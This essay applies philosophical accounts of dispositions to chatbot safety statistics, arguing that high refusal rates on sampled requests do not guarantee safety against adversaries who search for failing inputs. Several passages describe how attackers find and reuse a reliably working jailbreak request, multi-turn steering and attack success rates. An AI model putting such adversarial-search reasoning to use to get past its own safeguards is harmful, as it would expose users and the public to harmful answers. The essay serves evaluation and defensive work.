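# What a high rate of safe behaviour guarantees when an adversary chooses the inputs

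## Safety as a disposition, and why it matters who picks the cases

Developers of AI chatbots usually report safety as a rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refused in a test. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test that used harmful prompts in seven languages, covering 16 areas of the company's usage policy. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, 99.53% of the answers did nothing to further the harm. Such figures describe how a system behaved in a test, but readers tend to take them as forecasts of how it will behave with people who had no part in the test, some of whom want it to fail. Whether the figures support those forecasts is partly a statistical question and partly an older philosophical question about dispositions.

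### A glass and a chatbot

A disposition is a property that consists in how a thing would behave in certain conditions. A wine glass, for example, is fragile because it would break if struck, even if it stands untouched in a cupboard for a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the blow the stimulus condition and the breaking the manifestation, meaning the behaviour that shows the disposition. Both are hard to specify for an everyday word like "fragile". A blow surely counts as a stimulus, but twisting or shaking might too, and a house of cards is fragile although it collapses rather than shatters.

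For a chatbot, the relevant disposition is to refuse (the manifestation) when it receives a harmful request (the stimulus). The boundaries of both are about as vague as those of fragility. In Anthropic's test, the model sometimes refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details. Anthropic grades conservatively and marked many such answers as failures, including some that actively discouraged the user. A more lenient grader would have reported a higher rate of safe behaviour for the same answers.

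"If something struck it" covers a tap from a teaspoon, a fall onto carpet and a fall onto stone, and a fragile glass will survive some of these. A case is one such situation, specified in full. For a chatbot, that means the exact wording of the input, its language, any earlier conversation, and any standing instructions from the company that runs the service. Changing one word makes it a different case. The standing instructions alone can matter a good deal. When Anthropic ran the same evaluation without the instructions that claude.ai uses, the share of harmless answers was 94.67%.

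A refusal rate is also hard to interpret until one knows whether the tester left on the filters that often inspect a chatbot's requests and answers. These filters are like packing material that lets a glass survive a blow. Many philosophers say that the wrapped glass is still fragile and that the packing is a mask, something outside the glass that stops the disposition from showing without removing it. Others reply that the wrapped glass has only the disposition to break if struck unwrapped. Anthropic's two figures leave out the real-time checks that it adds in production. For the index launched in *Toward a safer future* (2026), which compares the safety of many models, Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs models with downloadable weights without safety filters, since a motivated user could do the same.

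In a hypothetical example, a chatbot's developer draws 1,000 requests at random from the harmful requests in past traffic and sends each one to the chatbot once. The chatbot refuses 999 and complies with one.

To turn those results into a single number, the developer has to decide how much weight each case gets. These weights are the case distribution. Here every sampled request has the same weight, so a kind of request that made up a tenth of past harmful traffic determines about a tenth of the score. The failure rate, p, is the weighted share of cases in which the safe behaviour does not appear. The invented chatbot's measured failure rate is 1 in 1,000.

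A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same case can come out safe on one try and unsafe on the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a fixed query produces an unwanted behaviour, and for many queries it was below 1% but above zero. Such a case adds to p in proportion to its chance of failure. A low p is not enough to make a chatbot good, because one that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero but be useless. This is why Artificial Analysis also scores models on answering harmless requests.

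Some philosophers hold the proportional account, on which a thing has a disposition if and only if it would manifest the disposition in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. On that view, 999 refusals in 1,000 seem ample reason to call the chatbot disposed to refuse. Whether they are also a reason to expect it to refuse the next request depends on where that request comes from.

### How the next request arrives

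If future harmful requests are drawn at random from the same traffic as the test requests, a 99.9% refusal rate in testing can be used to predict what the chatbot will do. It has about a 0.1% chance of complying with each such request, so it will comply with about ten of the next 10,000. These figures are estimates and could be somewhat off, but more testing of the same kind would improve them.

Even here, a small failure rate can mean many failures. Jones and colleagues point out that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If the invented chatbot received a million harmful requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about a thousand harmful answers daily. Jones and colleagues built a method that uses a small test to forecast how bad the worst queries in a much larger deployment will be. When they used 900 samples to predict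 the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they treat a shift between the two as a separate reason why a test can miss failures.

Such a shift need not involve any ill will. The developer may launch in a new country, or sell the chatbot to schools. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 test requests were in English and 100 in Portuguese, and that the single failure was in Portuguese. The measured failure rate is then zero in English and 1% in Portuguese. If the service opens in Brazil and half of the harmful requests now arrive in Portuguese, the overall rate becomes half of 1%, or 0.5%, five times the published figure, although nobody has touched the chatbot. And this calculation borrows an assumption that the test did not establish: that within each language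 the chatbot will go on failing as often as before. If the new users ask for different things, or ask in a different way, the assumption may be false. (One failure is also a thin basis for a rate of 1%.)

Failures in real tests also cluster this way. Claude Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points lower than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, on harmful requests sent without standing instructions, and Anthropic traced most of the gap to one subject, illegal substances. A service that receives a larger share of drug questions than Anthropic's test included would see a different overall rate. A published rate can also make a model look less safe than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI built one of its test sets for GPT-5.4 Thinking from conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and cautioned that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic".

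Suppose that the next request comes from someone searching for one that will make the chatbot comply. This is adversarial case selection, in which someone who wants the system to fail chooses its inputs. Computer security has dealt with it for decades. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, described designing secure communication protocols as programming a computer whose answers are wrong "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted this with making software reliable, which he called programming Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Secure software has to survive an intelligent opponent who causes an error deliberately and then repeats it, rather than errors that occur at random.

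The invented chatbot complied with one request out of 1,000. Somebody who finds that request can send it every day. If the chatbot always answers it the same way, this person sees a failure rate of 100%, even though the developer's figure of 0.1% is still correct. The two rates differ because they are measured over different case distributions, past traffic for the developer and a single request for this person.

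The developer also cannot work out from the 0.1% how likely anyone is to find such a request. Imagine two chatbots that both fail in exactly 0.1% of cases drawn from the traffic. The requests that defeat the first have nothing in common, while those that defeat the second share a feature that a patient person would notice in an afternoon. A random test gives both the same score, yet an attacker may fail against the first and succeed at will against the second. The attacker's success depends on whether a failing case is within reach and how much effort it takes to find, and the rate measures neither. The rate is informative only when combined with some further fact about how the attacker searches. For example, an attacker who only drew at random from the developer's own traffic would fail 99.9% of the time.

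Anthropic's child-safety tests give some evidence of how far apart the figures can be. Without standing instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.90% of single harmful requests. It behaved appropriately in 84% (give or take 6 points) of conversations in which a simulated user, following a written persona and set of tactics, gradually tried to steer it towards harm. This difference does not isolate the effect of an adversary, because Anthropic graded the conversations by a different standard and each conversation gave the model several chances to go wrong. With the claude.ai instructions in place, the model scored 99.98% on single requests and 100% on conversations. Even so, a reader could not have predicted the 84% from the 99.90% alone.

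Evaluators have responded by testing with attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the chance that an attack seeking help with chemical weapons breaks a model's safeguards within one attempt. Of the 54 models covered, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 1.4% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 5.7%. The firm gathers its attacks through public competitions, so these rates are much closer to what an attacker would encounter than any rate on ordinary traffic. But they are still measured on a fixed distribution of known attacks, and a real attacker can try repeatedly and use new attacks.

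Some developers already separate the sources of requests in their reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for challenging prompts, representative prompts and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also lists challenging prompts and jailbreaks separately.

### Rates and guarantees

Much confusion about such figures comes from reading a claim as stronger than it is. "The chatbot refused 99.9% of the test requests" gives a rate for a particular distribution of cases. A new failure does not refute it, since a chatbot with a 0.1% failure rate should fail occasionally.

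A guarantee with a stated probability sets a ceiling on the failure rate and states how often the method may set that ceiling too low. From one failure in 1,000 random draws, the invented developer can state with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 0.5%. A developer who always computed ceilings this way would set them too low in no more than one test in twenty. The ceiling is five times the measured rate because 95% confidence requires that margin. The guarantee holds only for requests that arrive by the same random draw.

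A guarantee without exception means that no case in a stated set fails, so one counterexample refutes it. Simple rules can sometimes provide such a guarantee. If a program discards every message longer than 2,000 characters before it reaches the chatbot, a programmer can read the rule and check that none of those messages gets through. The invented chatbot could also have a trivial guarantee of this kind. If it always gives the same answer to the same input and nobody alters it, it will refuse each of the 999 requests again, but it may not refuse a request that differs from one of them by a comma.

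Developers do not usually claim this much for chatbots. Anthropic reported that it had found no jailbreak of critical severity for Claude Fable 5.1, but said it did not expect its classifiers, the filters around the model, to be "perfectly robust". One of its outside testers, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests testing the model's cybersecurity safeguards, without getting a working exploit from that model alone. This is useful to know, but it shows only that this amount and kind of searching did not succeed.

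### Who has to judge such claims

The question matters to developers when they decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to put around it, and to outside evaluators when they choose what to test and which number to publish. Artificial Analysis, for instance, intends its index to help people choose a model for their own purposes, so a customer may rely on a distribution of cases that someone else selected. Regulators have to decide what a developer's figures are evidence of. Anthropic keeps a compliance framework that describes how it assesses and reduces the most serious risks, for regimes that include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

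Anyone in these positions can start by stating the claim exactly, as a proportion of cases, and deciding which cases count and how heavily. They can then choose what "robust" should mean: a low failure rate on average, a low rate under a range of case distributions, or no failures at all. These decisions determine what to measure on randomly drawn cases. An attacker's repeated attempts need a separate estimate, and deliberate search can find failures that random testing would almost never find. The remaining questions are in which special circumstances a high rate amounts to a worst-case guarantee and, where it does not, how far the developer can limit the cases an attacker can reach.

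## Stating the claim: a disposition as a proportion of cases

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers usually defined a disposition with a single "if" sentence rather than a proportion of cases. On this simple conditional analysis, x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C were the case, where M is the manifestation and C is the stimulus condition. A glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. A chatbot is disposed to refuse harmful requests if and only if it would refuse if someone sent it one. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed the analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

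The standard way to check such a sentence is to consider the situations where C holds and everything else is as close as possible to the actual situation. The sentence is true if x does M in all of them. Less similar situations do not matter, so a chatbot could satisfy the analysis by refusing the harmful request it would most easily have received, whatever it did with the others.

### Finks, masks and mimics

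The simple analysis fails even for simple objects. C. B. Martin's example is a wire, which is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. He imagined connecting a dead wire to a machine, the electro-fink, that makes the wire live as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct if touched, so the analysis counts it as live while it is still dead. In reverse, the machine makes a live wire dead at the first touch, so the analysis counts the wire as dead while it is still live. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if it would disappear as soon as it was tested.

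*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) describes a similar case, in which a sorcerer is fond of one fragile glass. He has done nothing to the glass, but would cast a spell to toughen it the moment anything struck it. Until then, the glass is an exact duplicate of the others from its production line, so Lewis concluded that it is as fragile as they are, even though it would survive a blow.

Masks, such as packing material, cause a different problem, because the packed glass keeps its fragile structure throughout the blow while the packing interrupts the process that would have broken it. A mimic makes a thing behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. The standard example, which Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, is the Hater of Styrofoam, who tears a styrofoam dish apart on hearing the sound it makes when struck. The dish would end up broken if struck, but few people would call it fragile.

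Mimics, cases in which a system behaves as if it had a disposition that it lacks, can spoil a safety test. For example, a chatbot with poor Welsh may answer harmful requests in Welsh with harmless nonsense. A grader who counts harmless answers will mark all of these as safe, but the chatbot has not refused anything, and a later version with better Welsh may comply.

Lewis repaired the analysis by appealing to an object's intrinsic properties, which belong to the object itself and not to its surroundings. Slightly simplified, x is disposed to M when C if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if C were the case and x kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause x to M. The sorcerer's glass now counts as fragile, because its molecular structure would cause it to break if that structure lasted through the blow. The packed glass still does not, because its structure does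 last and the glass does not break. To deal with masks, Lewis described the stimulus more carefully. For instance, a poison is a substance disposed to kill if someone swallows it without its antidote.

### The block with one weak corner

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, call this last strategy "getting specific" and argue that it fails no matter how specific one gets. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, explains their reasoning, then criticises their alternative.

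Suppose that "fragile" means "would break if dropped" under exact conditions: on Earth, from one metre up, onto a surface of a stated hardness, through air of a stated density. A sturdy concrete block might withstand almost any treatment but break if it lands on one particular corner at just the right angle and with exactly the right force. If the definition happens to specify those conditions, the block counts as fragile, though nobody would call it that. Similarly, a crystal glass might break in every ordinary fall except one precise kind, and a definition built on that fall would wrongly count the glass as sturdy. An object can therefore satisfy one exact conditional without being fragile, and it can be fragile without satisfying all of them.

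A single test prompt checks one exact conditional of this sort, such as "It would refuse if sent precisely these words." That conditional can be true of a reckless chatbot and false of a very careful one.

Manley and Wasserman also argued from comparisons. A champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler, and the natural explanation is that it would break in more conditions. A conditional cannot express this difference in degree, because it is either true or false. A single conditional also doesn't suit a disposition that has no particular stimulus. A talkative person may talk when happy or sad, alone or in company, so there is nothing definite to put after the "if".

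Some critics replied in 2011 that the block refutes the single-conditional analysis only if we assume centring, which is optional. Suppose the block is falling onto its weak corner. Under centring, the actual fall determines whether "it would break if dropped" is true, so the conditional is true of the block and the analysis counts it as fragile. Without centring, the conditional could cover a wider range of falls and would then be false of the block. This point about the logic is fair, but dropping centring does not fix the analysis. If the conditional requires breaking in every fall in the wider range, it is also false of the crystal glass, which survives one kind of fall. If it requires breaking in most of them, it becomes a claim about proportions.

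### Counting the cases

A claim about proportions is what Manley and Wasserman proposed. Their formula, which they labelled PROP, is the best-known statement of the proportional account:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases.

A C-case is a way for C to come about, specified in every detail causally relevant to whether x does M. PROP gives the right answer about the block, which breaks in hardly any of its possible falls, and about the crystal glass, which breaks in nearly all of them. It also explains comparisons: one thing is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of cases. Finks and masks are no longer counterexamples. The sorcerer's glass would survive any fall that the sorcerer was watching, but the relevant cases include many falls with no sorcerer nearby.

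The 2011 critics held that a minor variant of the block also defeats PROP. Manley and Wasserman answered objections the same year and kept their account. Counting cases is another problem for PROP, because an object can hit the ground in infinitely many slightly different ways. If the weak spot on the block is a small area rather than a single point, infinitely many falls break it and infinitely many do not, so a count alone cannot show that breaking is rare. The cases need weights, as they did when the developer computed a failure rate.

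### A high chance in every case

Vetter objects to the word "would" in PROP. On the standard theory, a thing would break in a given case only if it breaks in every situation that fits the description of that case. But an object might have a 99% chance of breaking in every fall. Even the most precise description of a fall then leaves open a 1% chance that the object survives, so there is no fall in which it would break in this sense. The proportion of falls in which it would break is therefore zero, and PROP implies that the object is not fragile, which is absurd. Such objects may be common. John Hawthorne, whom Vetter cites, pointed out that on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, an ordinary fragile plate has a minute chance of flying off sideways when dropped.

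An object that is certain to break in 99% of falls and certain to survive the other 1% differs from one that has a 99% chance of breaking in every fall. Two chatbots with the same failure rate can differ in the same way. Suppose both face the same 1,000 harmful requests, equally weighted. The uniform chatbot has a 0.1% chance of complying with each request. The weak-spot chatbot always refuses 999 of them and always complies with the remaining one. The failure rate p is the sum of w × q over all the cases, where w is the weight of a case and q is the chance of failure in it. For the uniform chatbot, p = 1,000 × (0.001 × 0.001) = 0.001. For the weak-spot chatbot, p = 0.001 × 1 = 0.001.

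Against the uniform chatbot, no request works better than any other, but an attacker who keeps repeating any one of them will eventually succeed, after about 1,000 attempts on average if the attempts are independent. Against the weak-spot chatbot, most requests never work, however often the attacker repeats them, but one works every time, so the attacker has to find that request.

The invented developer's test sent each request only once, so its result fits either chatbot. Sending the failed request ten more times would nearly always show which one it was. The weak-spot chatbot would comply all ten times, and the uniform chatbot would have a 99% chance of refusing all ten times. Real systems probably mix the two patterns, since the small chances of failure that Jones and colleagues estimated may differ from one query to the next.

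Vetter repairs PROP by counting complete histories of the world instead of types of fall. In any one history the plate either breaks or does not, which removes the chances that were a problem for PROP. A thing is then fragile if it breaks in enough of the histories in which it falls. This gives the right answer about the plate. But if the share of histories matches the chances, the uniform chatbot and the weak-spot chatbot get the same score, because each refuses in 99.9% of the histories.

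Manley and Wasserman had suggested another solution, replacing "would" with "would probably", so that a thing is fragile if, in enough cases, it has a high enough chance of breaking. Vetter complains that this needs two thresholds, one for the share of cases and one for the chance within each case, when one would do. This objection has some force against a theory of what "fragile" means, but in a safety claim the second threshold is worth the added complexity because it distinguishes the two chatbots. "In every case, the chance of refusal is at least 99.9%" is true only of the uniform chatbot, while "In 99.9% of cases, refusal is certain" is true only of the weak-spot one.

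Chance also makes masks harder to identify. Turyn's *On dispositional masks* contrasts a fair coin with a wrapped glass. The coin is disposed to land heads half the time, and nothing has masked that disposition when it lands tails. Bubble wrap that cuts a glass's chance of breaking from 100% to 10% does mask its fragility, even when the glass breaks. Similarly, a 10% rate of harmful answers could come from a model that complies with one harmful request in ten, or from a model that always complies but has a filter blocking nine answers in ten.

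### How large is a suitable proportion?

Vetter also criticises the word "suitable". In an everyday setting, a typical fragile thing breaks in at least about 70% of the cases where somebody drops it. Manley and Wasserman describe a man, Fred, who is disposed to become violent in the evening and does so on about a third of evenings. They also suspect that fragility might be the disposition to break in any situation, dropped or not. A fragile glass is safe in a cupboard in most possible situations, so on that reading the proportion could be below 1%. Vetter concludes that "suitable proportion" can stand for almost anything between "at least one" and "all". If someone asks what the proportion has to be suitable for, the only ready answer is that it must make the statement about the disposition true, which doesn't help anyone trying to find out whether the statement is true.

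The word "disposed" therefore doesn't specify a proportion of cases, and ordinary usage doesn't supply one either. Vetter's later paper *Dispositions without Conditionals* reports 226 relevant uses of "disposed to" in a 425-million-word corpus of American English. In 221 of them the subject was a person or some other agent, and the phrase often meant roughly "willing to". None ascribed a lasting tendency to a concrete, inanimate object. The philosophers' sense of "disposed" is technical, and anyone who uses it in a safety claim has to define it.

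The choice of C affects the figure just as much. If one message in 1,000 to a chatbot is harmful, and the chatbot refuses every harmful message and nothing else, it refuses 100% of harmful messages and 0.1% of all messages. If it instead complied with 0.1% of the harmful messages, its developer could accurately report either one failure per 1,000 harmful messages or one per million messages overall.

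A usable claim states all of this. It might read: "On at least 99% of the harmful requests in this set, weighted by how often they occur in this traffic, the model has at least a 99.9% chance of refusing." A claim in this form can be checked without settling what a disposition is, which remains an open question in philosophy. *Dispositions and Powers* (Friend and Kimpton-Nye, 2023) surveys nine problem cases and eight strategies for analysing dispositions, then sketches a strategy of its own.

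### Breakable, fragile, robust, unbreakable

Vetter would drop the stimulus condition, partly because a single disposition can have many triggers. In *Multi-track dispositions*, Vetter (2013) notes that a fragile glass may break when a spoon hits it or a soprano sings to it, that old parchment may break at a touch, and that an old wooden chair may split when moved to a room at a different temperature. A definition that mentions only one trigger misses the others, and one that groups them all as "stress" fails when a fragile vase survives a change of temperature. Harmful requests are at least as varied as these triggers.

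On her alternative view, a disposition is a kind of possibility, best summarised as "x can M". Dictionary definitions support this view, since the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "soluble" as "capable of being melted or dissolved" and "fragile" as "liable to break". Whether a thing has the disposition depends on what it can do given its own make-up, while its surroundings vary as widely as possible. A vase packed in styrofoam is still fragile, because the styrofoam is part of the surroundings. The possibility has degrees. A brick can break too, but a fragile thing breaks in more of the relevant cases.

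Four everyday words then mark four positions on one scale. The right-hand column extends them to a chatbot.

| Word | What it requires | Counterpart for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Breakable | Breaks in at least one case | Complies in at least one case |
| Fragile | Breaks in a few cases | Complies in a few cases |
| Robust | Stays intact in most cases | Refuses in most cases |
| Unbreakable | Stays intact in every case | Refuses in every case |

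The concrete block is robust rather than fragile, but it is still breakable. Similarly, the chatbot that refuses 999 requests and complies with one can be disposed to refuse and still have a potentiality to comply, meaning that the way it is built allows it to comply. The disposition and the potentiality are consistent because the refusals and the compliance occur in different cases. Lewis even accepted that one glass might at the same time be disposed both to break if struck and not to break if struck, though only if one of the two dispositions was finkish.

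An adversary can succeed as long as the chatbot has the potentiality to comply. A developer who wants to promise that nobody will get a harmful answer therefore has to show that the chatbot lacks this potentiality, at least within some stated set of cases. In the table's terms, the developer needs evidence that the chatbot is unbreakable but has evidence only that it is robust.

Objections to the possibility view make the proportion view more attractive. In 2011 Manley and Wasserman argued that possibility is too weak for some dispositions. Vetter quotes their example of an atom that remains stable in a fair share of possible situations but still does not count as disposed to remain stable. Refusing looks similar, since nobody would call a chatbot safe just because it can refuse. Vetter replies that stability and robustness are negative properties. A thing is stable if it is not susceptible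 to change, just as it is unbreakable if it cannot break. By the same reasoning, we learn less about a chatbot's safety from "it is disposed to refuse" than from "it cannot be brought to comply".

Taken literally, that second statement is too strong for most chatbots. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random may give a tiny probability to almost any answer, just as the falling plate has a tiny chance of flying sideways. A developer can instead promise that the chance of a harmful answer doesn't exceed some limit, such as one in a billion, in any case in the stated set. This still differs from a high average, because the weak-spot chatbot breaks the promise on a single request, however many others it refuses.

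Vetter also considers grading possibilities by closeness instead of proportion. On that view, a thing can easily break if it breaks in at least one situation close enough to a normal one. She rejects this as an account of fragility because falling onto that corner may be a perfectly normal way for the block to fall, and a single breakage would then make the block count as fragile. But closeness captures a defender's worry better than proportion does, since an attacker needs only one failing case that is easy to reach.

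### Does the weak corner refute PROP?

According to PROP, the block is not fragile, yet anyone who knows about the corner, even a child, can break it at will. It may therefore seem that PROP must be wrong.

But PROP is a theory of when it is correct to call something fragile, and it matches ordinary usage, since people would still call the block sturdy after hearing about the weak corner. The example instead refutes the inference from "it is not fragile" to "nobody will manage to break it". That inference holds only if falls onto the weak corner are about as rare in practice as they are among the possible falls, which is a reasonable assumption when the block falls off a lorry but false when a saboteur chooses how it falls.

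Manley and Wasserman let context determine what proportion counts as suitable. A defender of PROP might also let context give more weight to the falls that a saboteur would choose. The block would then break in most of the weighted cases and would count as fragile. But according to the argument about the block that Vetter reports, people don't call it fragile in any context. "Vulnerability" is a better word for what the saboteur exploits. In an example that Vetter takes from Jennifer McKitrick, a city's vulnerability to attack can depend on its defences and on where the enemy is, as well as on the city itself. Similarly, the block is vulnerable to a person who knows about the corner and much less so to a person who does not. Anyone who claims that a chatbot is invulnerable likewise has to specify which adversaries they mean.

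People have good reason to ignore saboteurs when they talk about dispositions. A word like "fragile" guides ordinary handling, and for that purpose the proportion of cases in which a thing would break is the right thing to know. Manley and Wasserman, quoted by Vetter, point out that people treat fragile things with care because they know that "many kinds of rough behaviour would lead to breaking". A removal worker who hears that the block is not fragile will leave off the padding and will very rarely regret it, because accidental knocks are not aimed at the block's weak corner.

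Vetter describes two people, Ann and Betty, who get angry in roughly the same proportion of cases. Ann gets angry whenever anyone shouts at her, even slightly, and at no other time. Betty may lose her temper at many unrelated things, such as a stare, a polite request to wait or the wrong dessert. Vetter counts Betty as the more irascible, and observes that a warning about Betty matters more because the situations that anger Ann are easier to avoid. That is sound advice for a colleague who wants to avoid an outburst, but it can mislead someone defending against an attack. Someone who wants to provoke an outburst would choose Ann, because shouting at her always works.

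## Choosing which cases count and how much

How often Ann gets angry depends on how often people shout at her, so in a quiet office she may go a year without an outburst. The proportional account has no rule for weighting the cases in which people shout at her, or for weighting the inputs to a chatbot.

### Why counting does not settle it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the trouble with PROP is that it is "extremely difficult to make sense of talk of proportions" of cases. Vetter's own view has much of the same difficulty, because it also compares how many cases a thing breaks in.

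Part of the problem is that there are infinitely many cases. Two infinite sets have the same cardinality, or size, if their members can be paired one to one. Each point on a one-centimetre line can be paired with the point ten times as far along a ten-centimetre line, so the short line has as many points as the long one. By the same reasoning, there are as many falls that break the concrete block as falls that do not, and most other sets of cases are also equal in size.

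Measuring the cases instead of counting them still leaves a choice, because there is usually more than one way to measure them. For example, suppose a glass breaks whenever it falls from more than one metre. If we consider falls from up to four metres and weight all heights equally, the glass breaks in three quarters of them. Impact speed grows with the square root of height, so a one-metre fall ends at half the speed of a four-metre fall. If we weight all impact speeds equally instead, the glass breaks in half of the same falls, and nothing about the glass makes height a better scale than speed.

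A chatbot has a finite number of possible inputs, because it accepts them only up to some maximum length, but counting every input equally still gives a misleading failure rate. A typical model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible inputs by 100,000, so more than 99.99% of all possible inputs have the maximum length, and nearly all of those are gibberish. A chatbot that complied with every harmful request anyone has ever written could still have a failure rate of almost zero by this measure.

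The weights therefore have to come from somewhere else. The Encyclopedia mentions closeness to the actual situation and the speaker's context. Closeness explains why a fall in the kitchen matters more than a fall on the Moon. But it would also make a glass kept above a stone floor more fragile than an identical glass kept above a carpet, which conflicts with the view of many philosophers, including Lewis, that exact duplicates share their dispositions.

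The Encyclopedia also requires a standard that ordinary speakers could know, since they use words like "fragile" without instruction. This requirement is hard for a theory of word meaning to meet, but it matters much less for a safety claim, because a developer can choose how much each case counts and publish those weights. The published weights may still not suit the reader's purpose.

Philosophers of probability call a version of this difficulty the reference-class problem. Suppose an insurer wants the chance that a particular 50-year-old will die within the year. The death rate is lower among 50-year-old marathon runners than among 50-year-olds in general, and higher among 50-year-old deep-sea fishermen. If the applicant is a fisherman who runs marathons, he belongs to all three classes, and the insurer cannot tell from the death rates alone which one to use. The next request to a chatbot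 also belongs to many classes, each of which can have a different failure rate. It may be a weekday message, a harmful request, a harmful request in Portuguese, and a request from someone who has already failed nine times today.

### One chatbot, three failure rates

A hypothetical chatbot receives three kinds of message. Harmless messages never get a harmful answer. Plain harmful requests get a harmful answer 0.1% of the time. Attacks, which are harmful requests written to get past the safeguards, succeed 20% of the time. Three people compute the chatbot's failure rate. One uses a log of ordinary traffic, another uses a benchmark (a fixed test set) of harmful requests, and the third uses a collection of past attacks.

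| Source of the weights | Harmless | Plain harmful | Attacks | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% | 0.003% |
| Benchmark | 0% | 95% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Past attacks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

The highest rate is more than 6,000 times the lowest, and all three people calculated correctly. Even in ordinary traffic, where only one message in 10,000 is an attack, attacks cause about two thirds of the harmful answers.

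The traffic rate helps predict how many harmful answers the service will give this month, and a shared benchmark lets a customer compare this chatbot with a rival. The third rate measures how well the chatbot resists known attacks, but the next attacker may succeed more or less often than it suggests. The rate could be too high because people tend to save and share attacks that worked, perhaps against older models. It could be too low if the developer trains the chatbot on the same collection of attacks, since this could cut the rate from 20% to 1% without making a new attack any less likely to succeed.

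A similar calculation is possible with a real model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. The scores come from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025). On a simple weighted average, a user whose work resembles the first test nine times out of ten and the second test otherwise could expect a score of about 87%, while a user with the opposite mix could expect about 59%. These mixes are invented, as were the ones in the original evaluation, but they show how much the weights alone can change a score.

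### Letting the context decide

A defender of the proportional account can reply that context determines the weights. Someone who is 1.85 metres tall counts as tall in a conversation about teachers but not in one about professional basketball players. Manley and Wasserman list context sensitivity among the things that a theory of dispositions must explain, and in their own theory the required proportion depends on context. A contextualist about safety would say that the weights do too. The relevant cases are the ones that customers produce when developers are discussing ordinary customers, but the ones that attackers would pick when attackers are present. A chatbot that fails in the attackers' cases is not disposed to refuse, in the sense that matters in that context.

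This reply leads to a dilemma, though it is attractive and matches how people talk about locks. The same padlock may be secure on a garden shed but not on a bank.

Suppose first that the context is fixed, for example as last month's traffic. The invented chatbot then does have a disposition to give safe answers, with a failure rate of 0.003%. But this rate weights cases by how often customers produced them, so an attacker who intends to produce different cases can accept it without changing any plans.

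Suppose instead that the attacker sets the weights. The failure rate is still the sum of weight times chance of failure, w × q, over all the cases. An attacker who knows where the chatbot fails will put all the weight on the reachable case with the highest q, so the failure rate equals that q. If the chatbot always answers the same input in the same way, each q is either 0 or 1, and the failure rate is either zero or 100%. Whether the "suitable proportion" of refusals is 60% or 99.9%, the chatbot then meets it only by refusing in every case the attacker can reach. Somebody who makes this claim could therefore say "every reachable case" instead of "a suitable proportion".

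This conclusion is slightly weaker when failures are random. The uniform chatbot fails on 0.1% of attempts whichever case the attacker picks, so the attacker's success depends on the chance of failure within the chosen case rather than on the proportion of cases that can fail.

A contextualist might look for a position between the two. Real attackers have limited time and skill, and few know where a chatbot fails, so the weights could come from the requests that a stated group of attackers actually finds. If one attacker in 200 finds a working request within a day, that proportion is informative. Rates based on public attack competitions, like Gray Swan's, are attempts to measure something of this kind. But such weights depend on what the attackers know, which can change overnight. If the successful attacker posts the request on a forum, the other 199 can use it, and the group's success rate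 could rise from 0.5% to nearly 100% without any change to the chatbot.

The reply also undermines one argument for PROP. That argument uses the concrete block to refute the rival theory of one exact conditional, and it assumes, as Vetter reports it, that no context makes the block fragile. If a conversation among saboteurs could shift all the weight to the weak corner, the block would be fragile in that context and would no longer count against the rival theory. The contextualist would have to rely on other arguments for PROP, such as the one from comparisons.

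One reply is that only words like "secure" vary with the enemy speakers have in mind. That seems plausible, but PROP would then explain words like "fragile" and not words like "secure", which are the kind that someone reading a safety claim with an attacker in mind is asking about.

### Weights from expected use

Software engineers faced the weighting problem decades before chatbots, and their standard solution is to weight each case by how often they expect it to occur in use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined an operational profile as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". In practice this is a list of everything the system does, with probabilities that add up to 1. Slides by Musa (1999) give part of the profile of a system that handles telephone calls. For a customer without a pager, a voice call that someone answers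 has a probability of 0.18, and a voice call that nobody answers has a probability of 0.17. A fax has a probability of 0.15.

Zhao computes the chance of a dangerous failure on the next use with the same sum of w × q. Each w comes from the profile, and q is 1 if the software fails on that demand and 0 otherwise. Two people with different profiles can therefore have different failure rates with identical copies of a program. Engineers accept this because they treat reliability as a property of the software in a particular person's use, so they don't need to say which user's rate is the real one.

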